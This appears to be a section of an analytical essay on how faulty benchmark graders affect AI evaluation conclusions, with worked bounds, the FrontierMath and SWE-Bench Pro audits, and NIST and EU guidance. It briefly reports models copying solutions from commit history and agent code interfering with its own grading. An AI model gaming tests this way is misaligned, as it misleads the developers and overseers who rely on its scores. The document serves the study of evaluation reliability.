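A faulty grader can also weaken the support for a conclusion without removing it. Suppose a test rejects every wrong solution but also half of the correct ones. If an evaluator is 0.90 confident that a model's solution is correct and the solution fails, that confidence should drop to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. A fail on a test that made no errors would have reduced it to zero.

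### What the remaining verdicts establish

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an evaluator learns that she can't trust the verdicts on 30 of them. The model passed 50 of the other 70. If it really failed all 30 doubtful tasks, it can do 50 of the 100, and if it really succeeded at all of them, it can do 80. Its true rate on this benchmark therefore lies between 50% and 80%. In general, with N tasks, U untrusted verdicts and P passes among the trusted ones:

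P/N ≤ true rate ≤ (P + U)/N

The evaluator doesn't need to know how often the bad tests err, or even what they returned. But if she knows the direction of their errors, she can use their verdicts to narrow the range. Suppose the model passed 12 of the 30 doubtful tasks, so that its published score was 62%:

| What the evaluator knows about the 30 tests | Lowest true rate | Highest true rate |
|---|---|---|
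| Nothing | 50% | 80% |
| They may fail good work but never pass bad work | 62% | 80% |
| They may pass bad work but never fail good work | 50% | 62% |

Many evaluators would instead drop the 30 tasks and report 50 out of 70, or 71%. That figure estimates the rate on all 100 tasks only if the model would do about as well on the dropped tasks. If hard tasks are harder to write tests for, 71% is too high.

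The range is enough to settle some claims but not others. It supports the claim that the model can do more than 40% of these tasks and rules out the claim that the model can do more than 85%. Whether the model can do more than 60% is undecided until someone checks the doubtful tasks. Claims about tasks outside the benchmark also carry the usual sampling uncertainty.

The range of possible true scores can be very wide if the evaluator knows how many tests are bad but not which ones. If the published score is 62% and any 30 of the 100 verdicts may be wrong, the true score could be anywhere from 32% to 92%. Readers can narrow that range if auditors publish a list of the faulty tasks and each model's verdict on every task, but not if they publish only an error rate.

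### When a ranking survives

Suppose a rival model passed 15 of the 70 trusted tasks. Its true pass rate is between 15% and 45%, depending on the other 30 tasks, so it is worse than the model above. If the rival had passed 30 of the 70, its range would be 30% to 60%, and either model could be better. Without further assumptions, showing that one model is better requires a lead on the trusted tasks larger than the number of untrusted ones.

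This standard is cautious, because the ranking in the second case would be wrong only if the rival should have passed at least 20 more of the doubtful tasks than the leader, despite doing much worse on the others. If the faulty tests fail every solution, both models fail the same tasks and their published ranking matches their ranking on the sound tasks, so an evaluator can usually trust the ranking but not the scores.

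FrontierMath is probably a case of this kind. It is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula, and scores 1 or 0. On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version after an audit that, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), addressed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* breaks this down:

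| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems before the audit | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems left | 295 | 43 |

Epoch reports that all scores rose and that the ranking of models stayed similar. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4 of the original problems, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. It scored 82% and 59% on the second version, according to The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results.

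Dropping problems can't explain most of this gain. The scores exclude a few public problems, so the first version had 290 scored problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 145 in Tiers 1–3 and 18 in Tier 4. If it had failed every problem that Epoch later removed, dropping those would raise its scores only to 51% and 44%. It must have gained about 90 passes in Tiers 1–3 and six in Tier 4. Epoch corrected enough problems to account for all of these passes, though some may come from differences between the two runs. Where Epoch changed the question and not just the answer, the model also faced a slightly different task.

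The similar ranking makes sense if most of the errors led the benchmark to reject correct answers. A model is unlikely to hit a wrong whole number by chance, so nearly every model fails a question whose answer key is wrong. Anyone who used the first version to judge which models were better at mathematics would have been roughly right, but badly wrong to conclude that the best models could solve about half of the problems in Tiers 1–3.

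OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to most of the problems. Even after the answers are corrected, comparing its models with others assumes that this access gave them no advantage. To check this, Epoch withholds some problems or their solutions from OpenAI and compares scores on those problems with scores on the rest. On the first version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro scored lower on the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3 (42% against 52%) but higher on those in Tier 4 (55% against 25%), and neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but Tier 4 has so few problems that only a very large advantage would show.

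### Withdrawing a benchmark

A benchmark's supporters can also stop using it, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. After its February audit of SWE-bench Verified, it encouraged developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, and after auditing SWE-Bench Pro, it retracted that advice. It recommended no replacement the second time, but called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. OpenAI thinks part of the problem is that the tasks came from real projects, where programmers write tests to check one particular change rather than every acceptable solution.

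Withdrawing a benchmark does not refute everything people concluded from it. The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, an increase of about 417 tasks. The engineers in OpenAI's audit judged 249 tasks broken. Even if all 249 went from a fail to an undeserved pass, the best models must have gained at least 168 passes on the other tasks, or 23 percentage points. So the broken tasks alone can't explain the improvement, although they make its size uncertain.

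However, this argument addresses only one of the benchmark's faults. The Decoder reports that some models had copied the correct solution from a project's commit history, the record of past changes to its code. A copied solution passes even a sound test, so it would be among the 168 passes. To show that the models had become better programmers, someone would also have to find and exclude the copied solutions.

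Because of that problem, Artificial Analysis, a firm that publishes model rankings, replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June 2026, before OpenAI's retraction. The replacement was DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve. The Decoder reports that after the switch, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77.

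Codex rose 11 points in the index because DeepSWE replaced SWE-Bench Pro, on which Codex had scored 31. If the index was then an equal-weight average of three benchmarks, as it is now, the rise implies a DeepSWE score of about 64. The Decoder gives 64 as the lowest of Codex's other scores.

But this doesn't show that bad grading had lowered Codex's score by 33 points. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE has 113 problems in five programming languages and gives agents brief prompts, whereas SWE-Bench Pro's prompts are detailed. Codex may be better at the kind of task DeepSWE sets. SWE-Bench Pro's tests may also have rejected some of Codex's correct work, or its rivals may have gained more from copying. The two index scores are compatible with any of these explanations.

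A later change to the index isolates the grader's effect much better. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis adopted version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench in November 2026. This version keeps the 66 tasks, instructions and working environments of version 4.0 and changes only the verifiers, the programs that grade the work. The new verifiers no longer reject certain valid solutions, and they make it harder for an agent's code to interfere with its own grading. Artificial Analysis ran them on the outputs it had saved, so any change in an agent's Terminal-Bench score came from the grading.

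An attempt keeps its old score after the rescoring if the new verifiers can't grade it, or if its score changed only because a verifier gives different results from one run to the next. A reader who distrusts the old verifiers should treat those attempts as unknown and work out a range of possible scores. Overall index scores from before and after the rescoring also can't be compared, because Artificial Analysis replaced another of the index's three benchmarks in the same month. The index had eight versions between May and November 2026, and DeepSWE lasted only until October.

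### Decisions that people have already made

OpenAI says its evaluation results inform its decisions about safety and model releases, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities. It warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It doesn't name any decision that the faulty coding tests affected.

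When a grader fails, a decision that relied on it loses some support but may still have been right. The developer can check whether any score that is still possible would have changed the decision. Suppose a company releases models without extra safeguards only if they can do fewer than 20 of 100 hacking tasks. The graders for 30 of the tasks turn out to be faulty, and a model passed 10 of the other 70, so it can do between 10 and 40 of the 100. The company no longer knows whether the model is below the limit of 20. If the limit had been 45, the decision to release would stand.

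Reviewers needn't check all 30 doubtful tasks to find out whether the model has exceeded the limit. It stays below the limit if it deserves at most nine more passes, so they can stop once they have confirmed 21 fails. They can also stop if they confirm ten passes first, because the model has then exceeded the limit.

Other evidence may also support the decision, as it did when METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol. That evidence helps only if it doesn't have the same fault as the grader. A second coding benchmark that takes its tests from the same kind of project would be a poor substitute.

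### Which mistake costs more

The urgency of the review depends on which way the grader erred. A test of dangerous capabilities asks whether a model can do something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, and a pass means that it can. A safety test asks whether the model behaves well, for instance by refusing to help a poisoner, and a pass means that it does. The same error therefore has opposite consequences:

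| | Wrong pass | Wrong fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | The developer delays or restricts a model that lacks the ability | The developer releases a model without noticing the ability |
| Safety test | The developer releases a model that behaves badly | The developer delays or retrains a model that behaves well |

Overly strict graders are thus the greater danger when measuring hacking ability, and overly lax ones when measuring refusals. Auditors should choose which results to inspect accordingly. Many audits of answer keys and software tests have checked only the fails, which is a sensible way to start with a dangerous-capability test. In a safety test, checking only the fails would miss every mistake that could lead to the release of a badly behaved model.

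Coding benchmarks can be harmless or alarming, depending on how they are used. If a developer uses coding scores to judge whether its model could speed up AI research dangerously, tests that are too strict make the model look safer than it is by lowering its score. Finding such tests then serves both the developer's commercial interest and the public's interest in safety.

One can calculate how good the grader has to be. Let q be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, M the cost of missing it and D the cost of restricting a harmless model. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost if:

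q > D / (M + D)

If missing the ability is 19 times as costly as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model whenever q is above 5%. Suppose the developer gives the model a 30% chance of having the ability before the test, and assume that a capable model always produces a working attack and that the grader never passes a failed one. The table gives q after a fail:

| Grader's sensitivity | Chance of the ability after a fail | Best choice if a miss costs 19 times as much | Best choice if it costs 4 times as much |
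|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | Release | Release |
| 80% | 8% | Restrict | Release |
| 50% | 18% | Restrict | Release |
| 0% (fails everything) | 30% | Restrict | Restrict |

A grader with 80% sensitivity is good enough for the less serious mistake but not for the more serious one. Accepting a grader in Cohen's sense, as a premise for a particular purpose, can therefore be reasonable for one decision and unreasonable for another. The seriousness assigned to each mistake and the 30% are also judgements, and a company that wants to release its model has a motive to set both low.

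Reassuring conclusions are generally more vulnerable to a bad grader than warnings are. To show that a model can break into a network, an evaluator needs only one success, which an expert can confirm by reading the record, without relying on the grader. To show that the model can't, she has to rely on the grader for every attempt it marked as a failure. Similarly, one harmful reply that people have read and confirmed refutes the claim that a chatbot never gives harmful replies. The claim itself depends on the grader having missed none, so it loses its support if the only grader turns out to be unreliable.

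### Official guidance

Neither the American guidance nor the European code requires every evaluator to confirm that a grader is sound before reporting a result. Both are voluntary, although the European code helps companies meet a legal duty.

The American text is *NIST AI 800-2, Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the federal standards agency. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced it on 30 January 2026 as an initial public draft, with comments open until 31 March. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. NIST describes its contents as "preliminary best practices" and says that consistent practices for supporting the validity of AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

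In July 2026, the International Network's guidance on automated evaluation (NAAIMES, 2026) referred readers who evaluate AI agents to the NIST text, which it still cited as a draft. The network's guidance does not cover adversarial tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, so an evaluator who finds a broken grader after publishing a score will have to look elsewhere for advice on what to do with her conclusion.

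The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. Companies can comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose Safety and Security chapter deals with the most serious risks. They may also show compliance by other suitable means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, including by demanding information and recalling models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Safety and Security chapter may also shape what people expect of AI developers outside Europe.

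Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the chapter as requiring methods at least as good as the state of the art that "minimize under-elicitation and model deception". Under-elicitation means failing to draw out what a model can do, for example by giving it too little computing time or the wrong tools. The requirement guards against low scores that come from a poor attempt. But a grader that rejects working attacks also produces low scores, and giving the model more time and better tools won't reveal that fault.

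Appendix 3.5 requires companies to have independent outside evaluators test their models, which gives someone else a chance to notice a bad grader. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can't find qualified evaluators, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code. That comparison relies partly on similar benchmark results, which depend on graders. Tests that fail every solution shrink the gap between two models' scores, as the earlier example of strict tests showed, and can make a more dangerous model look similar to a safe one. The company could then avoid the outside evaluators who might have found the faulty tests.
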